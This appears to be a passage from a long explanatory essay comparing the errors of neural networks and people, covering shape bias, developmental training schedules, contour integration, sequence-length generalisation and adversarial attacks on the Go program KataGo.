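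The gap remains in networks newer than those of 2021. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures designed for networks trained on images from the web, kappa between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

### Which things a network treats as alike

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tests whether networks and people treat the same things as similar. It uses 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 people, who each saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. A network's choice was the picture left over after pairing the two that produced the most similar internal activity. Guessing would match people a third of the time, and because people often disagree with one another, no method could match them more than about 67% of the time.

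To separate the causes, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one respect. ResNet-50s trained toward different objectives matched people at substantially different rates. Different architectures trained toward the same objective scored about the same, although some were much better at classifying ImageNet. Making a network larger did not help. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied collections did best, at least after a simple linear adjustment was fitted to the human judgements. Even then, these networks matched people only 60% to 61.5% of the time, whether trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion. Two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, gave the same ranking of causes.

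This is evidence for the diet explanation. However, networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs designed to resemble human experience and bring networks closer to human perception, matched people's judgements less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared networks with the human brain in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*. According to a summary by Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, training on a version of ImageNet with 21,000 categories instead of the usual one did not significantly improve the match. The content of the pictures mattered more. Networks trained on objects matched the brain much better than networks trained only on places or only on faces.

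*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) ranked the causes the other way round. It tested 32 networks for 15 properties of human or monkey vision. One was Weber's law, under which people's ability to notice a difference between two sizes depends on their ratio rather than the absolute gap. Another was the Thatcher effect, in which people notice changes to a face more easily when it is upright. Architecture affected these properties more than the training images or training method did, and the networks clustered by architecture in a plot of all their results.

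Two differences probably account for most of the disagreement. The first is how much each cause varied. Rajesh and colleagues compared 14 architectures trained on the same images, but only three kinds of training image and eight networks that differed in training method. A cause looks weaker when it varies little in the sample, as Lewontin pointed out for genes and environments. The second is what the tests measured. Choosing the odd one out of a knife, a table and a candelabra depends on what the objects are and what people use them for, and a network can learn both from training examples. Weber's law and the perception of depth depend on how a network encodes size and layout, which its fixed operations affect more directly.

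Their results also show clear effects of training diet. The Thatcher effect appeared only in networks trained on faces. Among networks trained on ImageNet, many convolutional networks obeyed Weber's law but no transformers did. Transformers trained on scenes or faces did obey it. Someone who tested only the ImageNet networks would have blamed the transformer architecture for the transformers' failure to obey the law.

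### Similar errors from different features

Networks can misclassify the same pictures without relying on the same features. Qian and colleagues tested this with a measure whose maximum is not limited by accuracy. They used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two and scored every picture by its position along that direction. They did the same with each network's internal activity and correlated the scores. The scores of two observers, whether monkeys or networks, correlate highly if the same boats score as unusually car-like for both, even if neither observer misclassifies any of them.

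The two monkeys' errors correlated at 0.57. The errors of the 43 networks, all trained on ImageNet, correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average, and the more accurate networks correlated less. The networks were no more like one another than the monkeys were, and networks of the same family were much more alike than networks of different families. So training on the same photographs had not led the networks to a single solution, contrary to what the kappa studies suggest. Qian and colleagues attribute the conflict to kappa's sensitivity to accuracy. Their own evidence is limited because the standard for biological agreement is a single pair of monkeys, and because networks of one family often share a training recipe as well as a design.

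Feather and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural one does. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamer as the original, but often they could not recognise it at all. Some of this mismatch with human perception was specific to the network that had produced the metamer.

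The photographs are unlikely to explain a peculiarity of that kind, because other networks learned from similar ones. The architecture may not explain it either, since networks also differ in their random starting weights and training recipes. Training can reduce the problem. Qian and colleagues note that people find metamers more recognisable when they come from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

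### How much these comparisons can bear

Most of the networks in these studies were trained or pretrained on ImageNet, and nearly all of them learned by gradient descent. Their shared errors could therefore come from the photographs, the learning rule, or something that all common architectures share. Testing more networks of the same kind would not help determine which of these is the cause.

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object more broadly that prediction scores do not test causes. A network may predict which neurons fire or which pictures people misread because its features correlate with the ones people use, as texture correlates with shape in ordinary photographs. They say researchers should change one property of the pictures at a time and check whether the network responds as people do.

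CORnet-S has feedback connections like those in the visual cortex, and in 2020 it was the leading model on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the firing of neurons. Yet when Geirhos and colleagues tested it on the cue-conflict images, its errors were no more human than ResNet-50's. Both networks had a kappa of 0.07 with people, and their kappa with each other was 0.71. Feedback may have had little effect because the images were shown only briefly, which limited feedback in people too.

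Linsley and Serre accept that the failures are real but reply that better training data would fix them. Ranking existing networks cannot settle what causes the failures. The matched comparisons by Muttenthaler and colleagues partly address this problem, because they change the training objective and keep the architecture fixed. They show what changes a network's judgements, but not why people make theirs.

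The measurements are also noisier than they appear in most of the papers. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in kappa by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random from the existing data and recalculating kappa to see how much it varies. Even with 400 trials, 95% of the results fell within an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed the published data, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant. Rankings that put one architecture slightly ahead of another therefore deserve little weight, whichever explanation they support.

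People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) studied how people and models group the parts of a picture. Kappa between pairs of its ten human observers averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and some pairs of people agreed no better than many networks agree with people.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of human answers that a network appears to copy, whatever the network's accuracy. A network therefore no longer looks less human just because it makes fewer mistakes.

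## Changing the training images and keeping the network

Changing only a network's training images and checking whether the error goes away is a more direct test than comparing ready-made networks. Experiments like this provide the best evidence for the diet explanation, and most of them concern the preference for texture that caused the elephant-skinned cat to be classified as an elephant.

### Repainting a million photographs

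Geirhos and colleagues made their test pictures by *style transfer*, a technique that uses a trained network to redraw one picture in the style of another. The program adjusts the pixels step by step until the layout matches the first picture and the statistics of the small-scale patterns match the second. The outlines came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures came from 48 close-ups. Bottles, unlike elephants, have no distinctive surface texture, so their texture was a photograph of many bottles side by side.

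The researchers made the training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting photographs with a faster style-transfer program than the one used for the test images, so the network could not do well on the test merely by learning one program's quirks.

The small-patch BagNets provided a check that the repainting had removed the local cues. BagNet-9 had the right label among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% of repainted pictures, even after training on them. The full ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. A network could still learn to classify the repainted pictures, but only if it could relate distant parts of them.

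Retraining on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% and also shifted AlexNet and VGG-16 toward shape. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so the bias is not specific to ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues started the retrained networks from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, rather than random weights, because this gave better results. Their experiment therefore shows that new training images can overturn an established reliance on texture. It provides less evidence about networks never trained on ordinary photographs.

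### What the retrained network gained and lost

Training on the repainted images alone lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image together brought it back to 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above where it started.

The retrained network performed better than the original on almost every distortion in the researchers' own tests, such as added noise or low contrast, but worse on blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions including snow and image compression, training on the repainted pictures alone did not improve the average error score, which was 77.3, against 76.7 for the ordinary network. Training on a mix of repainted and ordinary pictures lowered it to 69.3.

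Geirhos and colleagues credited the gains to shape, which survives noise and rain better than texture does. Later work has questioned this. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated the possible causes by training some networks on edge drawings, which strengthen shape bias without any painting styles. According to the summary by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), it found that repainting may improve robustness independently of shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats it as only a hypothesis that more shape bias causes more robustness.

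Geirhos told The Register, a technology news site, in 2019 that the retrained model still fell for adversarial examples, and that "unfortunately a shape bias is not a solution" to them. The effect seems to run more easily in the other direction, since networks trained on adversarial examples develop a strong shape bias, according to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020).

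### A diet that starts out blurry

Newborns see badly, and their sight takes years to mature. A more realistic intervention than repainting imitates this development. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected decades of measurements of what people can see at each age from birth to 25 and turned them into a three-part schedule for degrading training pictures. Each pass through the training data corresponds to an age in months, and the pictures in that pass are degraded to match vision at that age.

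The program blurs each picture in inverse proportion to *acuity*, the ability to see fine detail. In a picture 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision (seeing at 20 feet what a normal adult sees at 600) corresponds to a blur with a spread of 4 pixels, and normal adult vision to a spread of about 0.13 pixels.

*Colour sensitivity* sets the mix of the coloured picture and a grey copy. If S is the sensitivity at a given age, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult, each pixel becomes (1 − S) × grey + S × colour.

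*Contrast sensitivity* is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. To imitate it, the program splits a picture into waves. Broad waves carry large areas of light and shade, and narrow ones carry detail. The program then deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity at age t as a fraction of the adult level, and β and λ are settings the researchers chose. In their balanced version β is 0.0001, so at birth the network loses waves weaker than roughly one ten-thousandth of the strongest. The threshold reaches zero when C reaches 1.

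Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million images with this schedule and tested it only on sharp ones. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Three versions of the schedule, which vary the length and severity of the early impairment, gave 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. On the same test, children aged four to six score about 0.88 and adults about 0.96. The researchers found no other network with as strong a shape bias, including vision-language models trained on far more data. The version with 0.70 was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% against 63.0%, while the version with 0.83 lost about four points.

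The results held across three training sets, for training with and without labels, and in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers. The diet explanation predicts this, since a single change to the training images shifted very different networks in the same direction.

The researchers ran two further controls to find out which part of the schedule mattered. When they shuffled the infant and adult pictures, the shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order, so the order of the images has an effect beyond their content. They also trained networks with only some of the three impairments. Blur alone raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with reduced colour raised it to 0.44. Reduced contrast alone raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong broad waves carry an object's outline, while the weak ones carry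 little more than faint texture, so deleting the weak waves leaves the outline. The researchers trained only one network for each of these conditions, but the gap between 0.44 and 0.73 is large.

The schedule also helped on tests unrelated to cue-conflict images. Across 16 kinds of degradation, accuracy at the highest severities was about twice the ordinary network's for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times for defects such as pixelation. The gains against blur are the least surprising, because the training includes blur but not noise or snow. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, also report better robustness after training networks without labels on videos of objects that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

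The schedule made the network more resistant to very small adversarial changes. The test used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction increases the network's error. At the strongest setting, which changed no pixel by more than 0.001, the ordinary network got 11% of the attacked pictures right and the schedule-trained one got 39%. These results don't show how the schedule would do against larger changes. Lu and colleagues also trained comparison networks on attacked pictures, with changes of up to 4/255, nearly sixteen times the 0.001 limit. Those networks resisted this type of attack well but did worse on random noise.

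The most demanding test used pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as the stalls of a market or the trees of a forest, together form the shape of another object, such as a guitar. People see the shape easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 named it in 8.7% of pictures, and the one trained on the version of the schedule that gave the strongest shape bias named it in 36.2%. Three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, named it in 15.2%, 21.2% and 12.5%. The comparison with these models deserves less weight than the others. The paper describes them as having been prompted to spot the shape, but the prompt it prints only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and never mentions a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene was following the prompt. All three models have also since been superseded.

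Some of the match with people comes from the settings. Lu and colleagues tried a range of values for the speed of ageing, the starting threshold and its rate of decay on a small training set, and picked three combinations based on how they traded accuracy against shape bias. They kept those settings for the larger training sets, which is a fair check, but the values don't come from measurements of infants. The paper also reports that the network acquired its shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age of two at which children show one. This parallel is weaker than it looks because the network's age depends on how many months each training pass represents, which was one of the settings.

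### A blurry start belongs to the child as well as the diet

A newborn's vision is blurry partly because the retina is immature and partly because the visual cortex is, even though the light reaching the eye is as sharp as it is for an adult. Lu and colleagues' measurements capture the combined effect, and they leave separating the two causes to future work. If a training diet is what reaches a learner from outside, much of what they call a diet is, in a child, a property of the learner.

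The schedule still counts as a change in the network's diet, because the program alters the pictures before they arrive and leaves the architecture and learning rule as they were. An engineer could get the same numbers to the trainable weights by building the filters into the network's first layer and changing them on the same schedule, just as the factor of five in the linear example could be applied to the photographs or in a fixed layer. But the network reached a shape bias of 0.90 without added feedback connections or any other brain-like circuit.

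If poor early vision is why people prefer shape, a child raised on nothing but labelled still photographs would still see them grey, blurred and faint for months, because the child's eyes would be immature. The child would therefore get something close to Lu and colleagues' schedule, and might well grow up to call the elephant-skinned cat a cat. So although the result shows how much a change of diet can change a network, it also gives a reason to doubt that a person raised on a network's diet would make a network's errors.

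Lu and colleagues support the idea with one observation of people. Children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens, can have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgery. The paper attributes this to the children missing part of the slow, blurry start of normal vision. But they also saw almost no patterns in their first months, which could explain the trouble even if a blurry start has no benefit.

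### Is the texture bias real?

All the shape-bias figures so far come from the same 1,280 pictures, which two recent papers criticize. Burgert and colleagues point out that the textures also carry colour and bits of outline, and that style transfer spreads them across the background, so texture covers far more of the picture than the object does. They add that people in the experiment answered by clicking on small icons of the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape.

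Burgert and colleagues tested how well each observer recognised objects when one kind of information was weakened or removed, rather than when cues conflicted. They altered 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered using written labels instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

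| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when texture was removed, but little more than a quarter when the smaller tiles were shuffled. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each tile, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend heavily on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

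This conclusion is compatible with the original measurement, because a network can classify images without a cue and still follow that cue when it conflicts with another. In the linear example, the two-number network's output for a cat with texture set to zero is 1/26, which is positive and therefore still means "cat". When texture contradicts shape, its output means "elephant". ResNet-50 may behave the same way, in which case classifying the elephant-skinned cat as an elephant remains an error that people do not make.

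The test rules out the simple account in which ResNet-50 detects texture and people rely on the outline. People's accuracy barely fell when the nine large tiles were shuffled, so they do not need the whole outline to recognise an ordinary photograph. The gap between people and the network also remained. On the 6 × 6 shuffle, people scored 76% and the network 28%.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods also remove features imperfectly. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates false edges where the tiles meet. Modern training often includes cutting out parts of pictures, which could prepare a network for shuffled tiles in particular. The researchers mainly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which may make ordinary networks look sturdier than they are.

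Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot tell what the texture in a cue-conflict image is meant to be. They asked 88 people to name the object behind each cue. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. This may explain a control in the original study, in which Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture. The participants still mostly chose the shape, perhaps because they could not recognize the textures rather than because their preference for shape was too strong to suppress.

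Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture right in 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The ratio can therefore rise because a network has become better at shape or merely because it has become worse at texture. With the developmental schedule, the network did become better at shape. The share of pictures it classified by shape rose during training, and by the later stages it was higher than with shuffled ages.

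Kim and colleagues replaced the old test with one that uses 6,000 pictures of shapes and textures that both people and networks can recognise, and scored each cue separately. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shape and texture pictures show different objects, so the scores don't measure a preference for either cue, but ordinary networks can recognise shapes when the pictures show them clearly.

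These objections weaken the comparison between people and networks more than the comparison of one network before and after retraining. Unreadable textures and outline icons could inflate the human figure of 95.9%, but they cannot explain why the same architecture, tested on the same pictures, relied on shape so much more after training on different images. Malhotra and colleagues also found a strong human preference for shape using artificial figures made without style transfer, so the preference does not depend on these pictures.

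Burgert and colleagues' results add to the evidence for diet. The same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% of its accuracy under fine shuffling after modern training, compared with 28% after basic training. Only part of that improvement is clearly due to diet, because the modern recipe changes regularization and the length of training as well as the pictures. When they trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of picture, it relied most on colour for medical images and most on texture for aerial and satellite photographs. Architecture may also matter, since EfficientNet stayed as dependent on local shape as the basic ResNet-50 despite a more recent training recipe. Burgert and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically measured the contributions of diet and architecture.

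### Shape answers without human shape perception

If retraining had given the network a human way of seeing, it should also do well on new tests of shape. Lu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. It had one of the highest shape biases on the cue-conflict images, but it named only 14.3% of the shapes hidden in scenes, and its internal activity still grouped those pictures by scene, not by shape. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high score on the usual test does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape. The network had learned to ignore texture in a certain kind of picture, which is enough to pass a test made of similar pictures.

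Their own network did better, since its activity grouped the scenes by hidden shape, but it still missed almost two thirds of the shapes that people find easily. The other evidence about its method comes from heat maps of the regions that most influenced its answers, which covered more of the object and less of the background than the ordinary network's did. A heat map can show that a network used the region around a cat's ears, but not whether it combined the ears and tail into a single form or treated them as separate clues.

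Lu and colleagues compared their network with people on shape bias and on accuracy under blur, but not on error consistency, and a network can match people's scores while making different errors. They also did not run a test like Malhotra and colleagues' to see whether the learned shape bias would survive training on new pictures where another feature predicts the label.

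## Changing the network and keeping the training data

Instead of retraining a network on new data, researchers can keep the training data and change the network's structure. If a small structural change removes an error that new data do not, the error comes mainly from the architecture. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from tasks that look trivial to people, such as following a dashed line, writing a string of letters backwards or adding two long numbers.

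### Following a dashed line

People see a row of dashes as one line even among hundreds of other marks, an ability vision scientists call *contour integration*. Most theories of it rely on links between neighbouring neurons in the same layer and on feedback from later layers, both of which standard image networks lack. If those theories are right, no training diet should teach these networks to do it.

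Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested this on feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones. Each picture contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the pictures, 12 patches lined up along a path and the rest had random tilts. The other half were copies with every patch in the same place, but with random tilts for those 12 as well. A network could therefore find the line only by comparing the tilt and position of one patch with the next. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to answer "line" or "no line", so guessing scored 50%.

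On the line task, AlexNet with random weights did not exceed 60% at any layer. After learning to recognise ImageNet objects, it reached 68%. ResNet-50 reached 69%, and a vision transformer reached only 58%, although its design lets it compare distant patches directly. The researchers then trained all of AlexNet further on about 5,000 pictures of the line task, and it reached 94.3% without any new connections. Its earlier failure was therefore due to its training, at least in the sense that further training on the task removed it.

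Doshi and colleagues also showed that this training works only on a suitable structure. They built four variants of AlexNet, called PinholeNets, with the same number of layers and filters but a narrower view. A unit in AlexNet's fifth layer takes in a patch 195 pixels wide, compared with 11, 17, 31 or 33 pixels in the PinholeNets. All four learned to recognise objects, with 46% to 54% accuracy. After the same extra training on lines, they scored 52%, 57%, 62% and 71% at the fifth layer, against 89% for AlexNet. An AlexNet that had stopped its ImageNet training halfway, and recognised objects no better than the PinholeNets did, also reached 89%. The two narrowest networks still did poorly when the answer was taken from a later layer, where every unit covers the whole picture. The task seems to need a view that widens gradually from layer to layer.

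Extra training raised AlexNet's best score by 26 points. Among networks that had all received the extra training, AlexNet's wider view added between 18 and 37 points. These gains overlap, because a network with only the wider view or only the extra training scores about 70% or below. As in the invented table of error rates, most of the improvement needs both changes, so it can't be divided into a share for structure and a share for training.

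To match people closely, AlexNet also had to be trained on lines of a single curvature. In an online experiment, 78 people looked for lines of different curvature, and they did worse as the lines bent more sharply. AlexNet trained on every curvature found the sharply bent lines more easily than people did. The difficulty of individual pictures for this network had a correlation of only 0.19 with their difficulty for people, and variation among people limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.79. Doshi and colleagues then trained 16 copies on one curvature each. The copy trained on lines that turn by 20 degrees from patch to patch reached a correlation of 0.77 without being trained on human answers.

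The researchers chose that curvature by trying alternatives, so the close match is partly a result of the search. But edges in natural scenes tend to turn by about 20 degrees between neighbouring pieces, and a person might acquire the same preference from looking at the world. Doshi and colleagues do not claim that people learn contour integration by practising it, and they leave open what a network would need to learn it from ordinary pictures.

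In another test, the network's structure set a firmer limit. People find it harder to judge whether two short lines are slightly offset when a shape surrounds them, but the task gets easier again when more copies of the shape appear beside it. AlexNet never learned to judge the offset inside a shape, even when trained directly on such pictures, perhaps because its first layer moves across the image in steps too coarse to keep the detail. VGG-19, a deeper network with finer steps, showed the human pattern after extra training, but clearly in only about two of the seven successful runs.

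### Reversing a string

Training still explains much of the line-finding results. Comparing different networks trained on identical sequences of symbols gives cleaner evidence for the role of architecture. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained several types of network on 15 tasks, with sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them at any length.

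One test task is to reverse a string of *a*s and *b*s, so that *aabba* becomes *abbaa*. The network reads the letters one by one, then receives a row of blanks and must produce one letter for each blank. A plain *recurrent network* has 256 numbers as its only memory and updates them after every letter. When the string ends, those numbers must distinguish it from every other possible string. There are about a trillion strings of 40 letters, and each extra letter doubles the count. Because the numbers have limited precision, the memory has a finite number of possible states. At some length, two different strings must therefore leave the network in the same state, and it will give the same answer for both.

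The same network can be given a *stack*, a pile of stored items where it can reach only the top one. It puts each letter of *aabba* on the pile as it reads. At the first blank it starts taking letters off, and they come back as *a*, *b*, *b*, *a*, *a*. The network needs to remember only whether it is reading or writing, so the procedure is the same for 5 letters and for 500. Delétang and colleagues looked inside the trained network and found that it used this procedure.

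The table gives the percentage of correct symbols on the longer sequences, for the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing scores 50%. In the parity task, the network must determine whether the number of *b*s is even. A *tape* is a memory in which the network can move back and forth.

| | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
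| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |

Each network saw about 128 million training sequences, and nearly all of them did well at the lengths they trained on. Their performance differed only on longer sequences, mostly in the order that the theory of computation predicts. This fits the alien-architecture explanation, since adding one part to the network removed an error that remained after millions of training examples.

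The results don't match the theory perfectly. For instance, a stack should be enough for solving simple equations, but the network with a stack scored only 56.2% on them. Small changes in the set-up also matter. Unlike the transformer in the table, one that wrote its answer one letter at a time and reread what it had written could duplicate strings perfectly.

Delétang and colleagues did not test people. Few people could reverse 500 letters in their heads, but nearly anyone could with pen and paper. Paper works much like the tape, so the comparison with a person depends on whether the person may use paper.

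### Lining up the digits

The transformer fails for a different reason. It takes in all the symbols at once and cannot tell their order on its own, so engineers add a *position code* to each one. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the codes for positions beyond 40 had values unlike any in training and disrupted all the later computation.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, changed the position code for long addition. Their networks read numbers with the units first, so 98 + 57 appears as 89 + 75. An ordinary code counts along the whole problem, so the units digits, 8 and 7, get positions 1 and 4, or 1 and 5 if the first number has three digits. The new code starts counting again at each number, so the units digits always get 1 and the tens digits always get 2. This matches digits of the same place value, as children do when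 they write sums in columns.

McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, using a new code that marks each digit's position within its number. The networks got 92.9% of sums with longer numbers, up to 100 digits, exactly right. Feeding the original input into every layer and running the same layers more than once raised this to 99.1%. Five networks of this type got at least 95% right with 120 digits, six times the training length. The best earlier codes worked up to about 2.5 times the training length.

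McLeish and colleagues describe this repair, which looks architectural, as "a simple modification to the data representation" in one place and an "architecture modification" in another. Earlier researchers had obtained some of the same benefit by changing only the input format, writing a matching letter before each digit, as in a6b7 + a1b6. The new code also required a change to training, in which each count started at a random number between 1 and 100 so that the networks would see the high codes needed for long sums. As with the factor of five in the linear example, the same repair can count as a change to the data or to the architecture.

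The repair is also narrow, because lining up digits was only one of the things the networks could not do. The researchers trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, the new code raised accuracy from 55% to 69%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, it lowered accuracy from 21% to 10%. When both grew, accuracy was below 5% with every code.

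Researchers are still trying to fix failures on longer inputs by changing the network. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) proposes a new recurrent unit, and *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) claims in its subtitle that tiny transformers get perfect results on longer problems.

### A blind spot in Go

In the board game Go, researchers have tried to fix one error by changing the network and by changing the training data, and neither removed it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beats it with a trick. The attacker gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is in danger. The attacker loses to human amateurs,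 and a Go expert on the team learned to carry out the trick without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training games. The researchers put an earlier version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. They also built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. After each change, they trained new attackers.

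| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows differ in attacker and amount of search, so they do not rank the defences precisely. The program plays at a superhuman level even when it searches far fewer than 512 positions per move, so a weak opponent should not win any of these games.

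Further training did help against known attacks. The version trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and the nine-round version nearly always beat the attackers it had already met. They usually lost to variations on the ring, such as a longer one or one with a smaller group inside. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to stop. The 91% attack was an exception, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. In most of these defeats, as with Perin and Deny's rotated digits, the program seems to have learned the examples without learning the rule.

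The transformer result rules out the most popular architectural explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network judges a group's safety from local patterns, which fail for large groups. A transformer isn't limited to local patterns, yet it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. It also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had trained only against the convolutional network.

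Tseng and colleagues think the cause is probably something the programs share. One candidate is self-play, in which each program learns by playing copies of itself. If those copies never threaten a ring, the program is not trained to respond to that threat. Another is deep learning in general, including gradient descent, which may favour solutions that work in common positions without representing the underlying rule. The experiments cannot separate these candidates, because every program, including the transformer, learned from its own self-play by gradient descent. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would test the first candidate, but they did not try it. They also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would recognise the threat.

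Unlike these programs, a human beginner can also be told the trick in a sentence. This could support the diet explanation, because the sentence is extra information. It could also support the alien-architecture explanation, because using the sentence requires a learner that can apply a stated rule to positions it has never seen.

### How the amount of data changes the ranking

Most experiments of this kind compare architectures on a single training set of fixed size. A structure that helps when data are scarce may matter less when they are plentiful, and a flexible network that does worse at first may overtake the structured one as data are added. Doshi and colleagues raise this possibility for their vision transformer, which may have scored 58% on the line task because it had too little training data.

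When Delétang and colleagues trained the network with a stack only on strings shorter than ten letters, it failed on longer ones, apparently because it had memorised the short strings. A comparison limited to that training set would have shown little benefit from the stack.

How models rank on contour integration may depend heavily on their training data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist et al., 2025) tested how well 50 people and more than 1,000 models recognised objects from fragments. People did well with few fragments, while most models barely beat chance. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. The preference for fragments that point in a direction, which models share with people, also grew with the size of the training set. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that models may learn contour integration from large amounts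 of data. However, models trained on billions of images usually also differ from the rest in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

More data did not have the same effect on strings. Delétang and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the length of training, and the failures on longer strings remained, though they could not rule out that far more training would eventually help. The difference is probably that more photographs include more broken outlines to learn from, while adding strings of up to 40 letters never gives the network a longer one.

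## Adversarial examples: features of the data or artifacts of the network

Networks failed on long strings and unusual Go positions that differed visibly from their training examples. They also fail on *adversarial examples*, pictures deliberately altered to cause a mistake, often too slightly for a person to notice. In the best-known case, the alteration changed a network's answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this change was too small to save in a standard image file, which stores each colour value as one of 256 levels.

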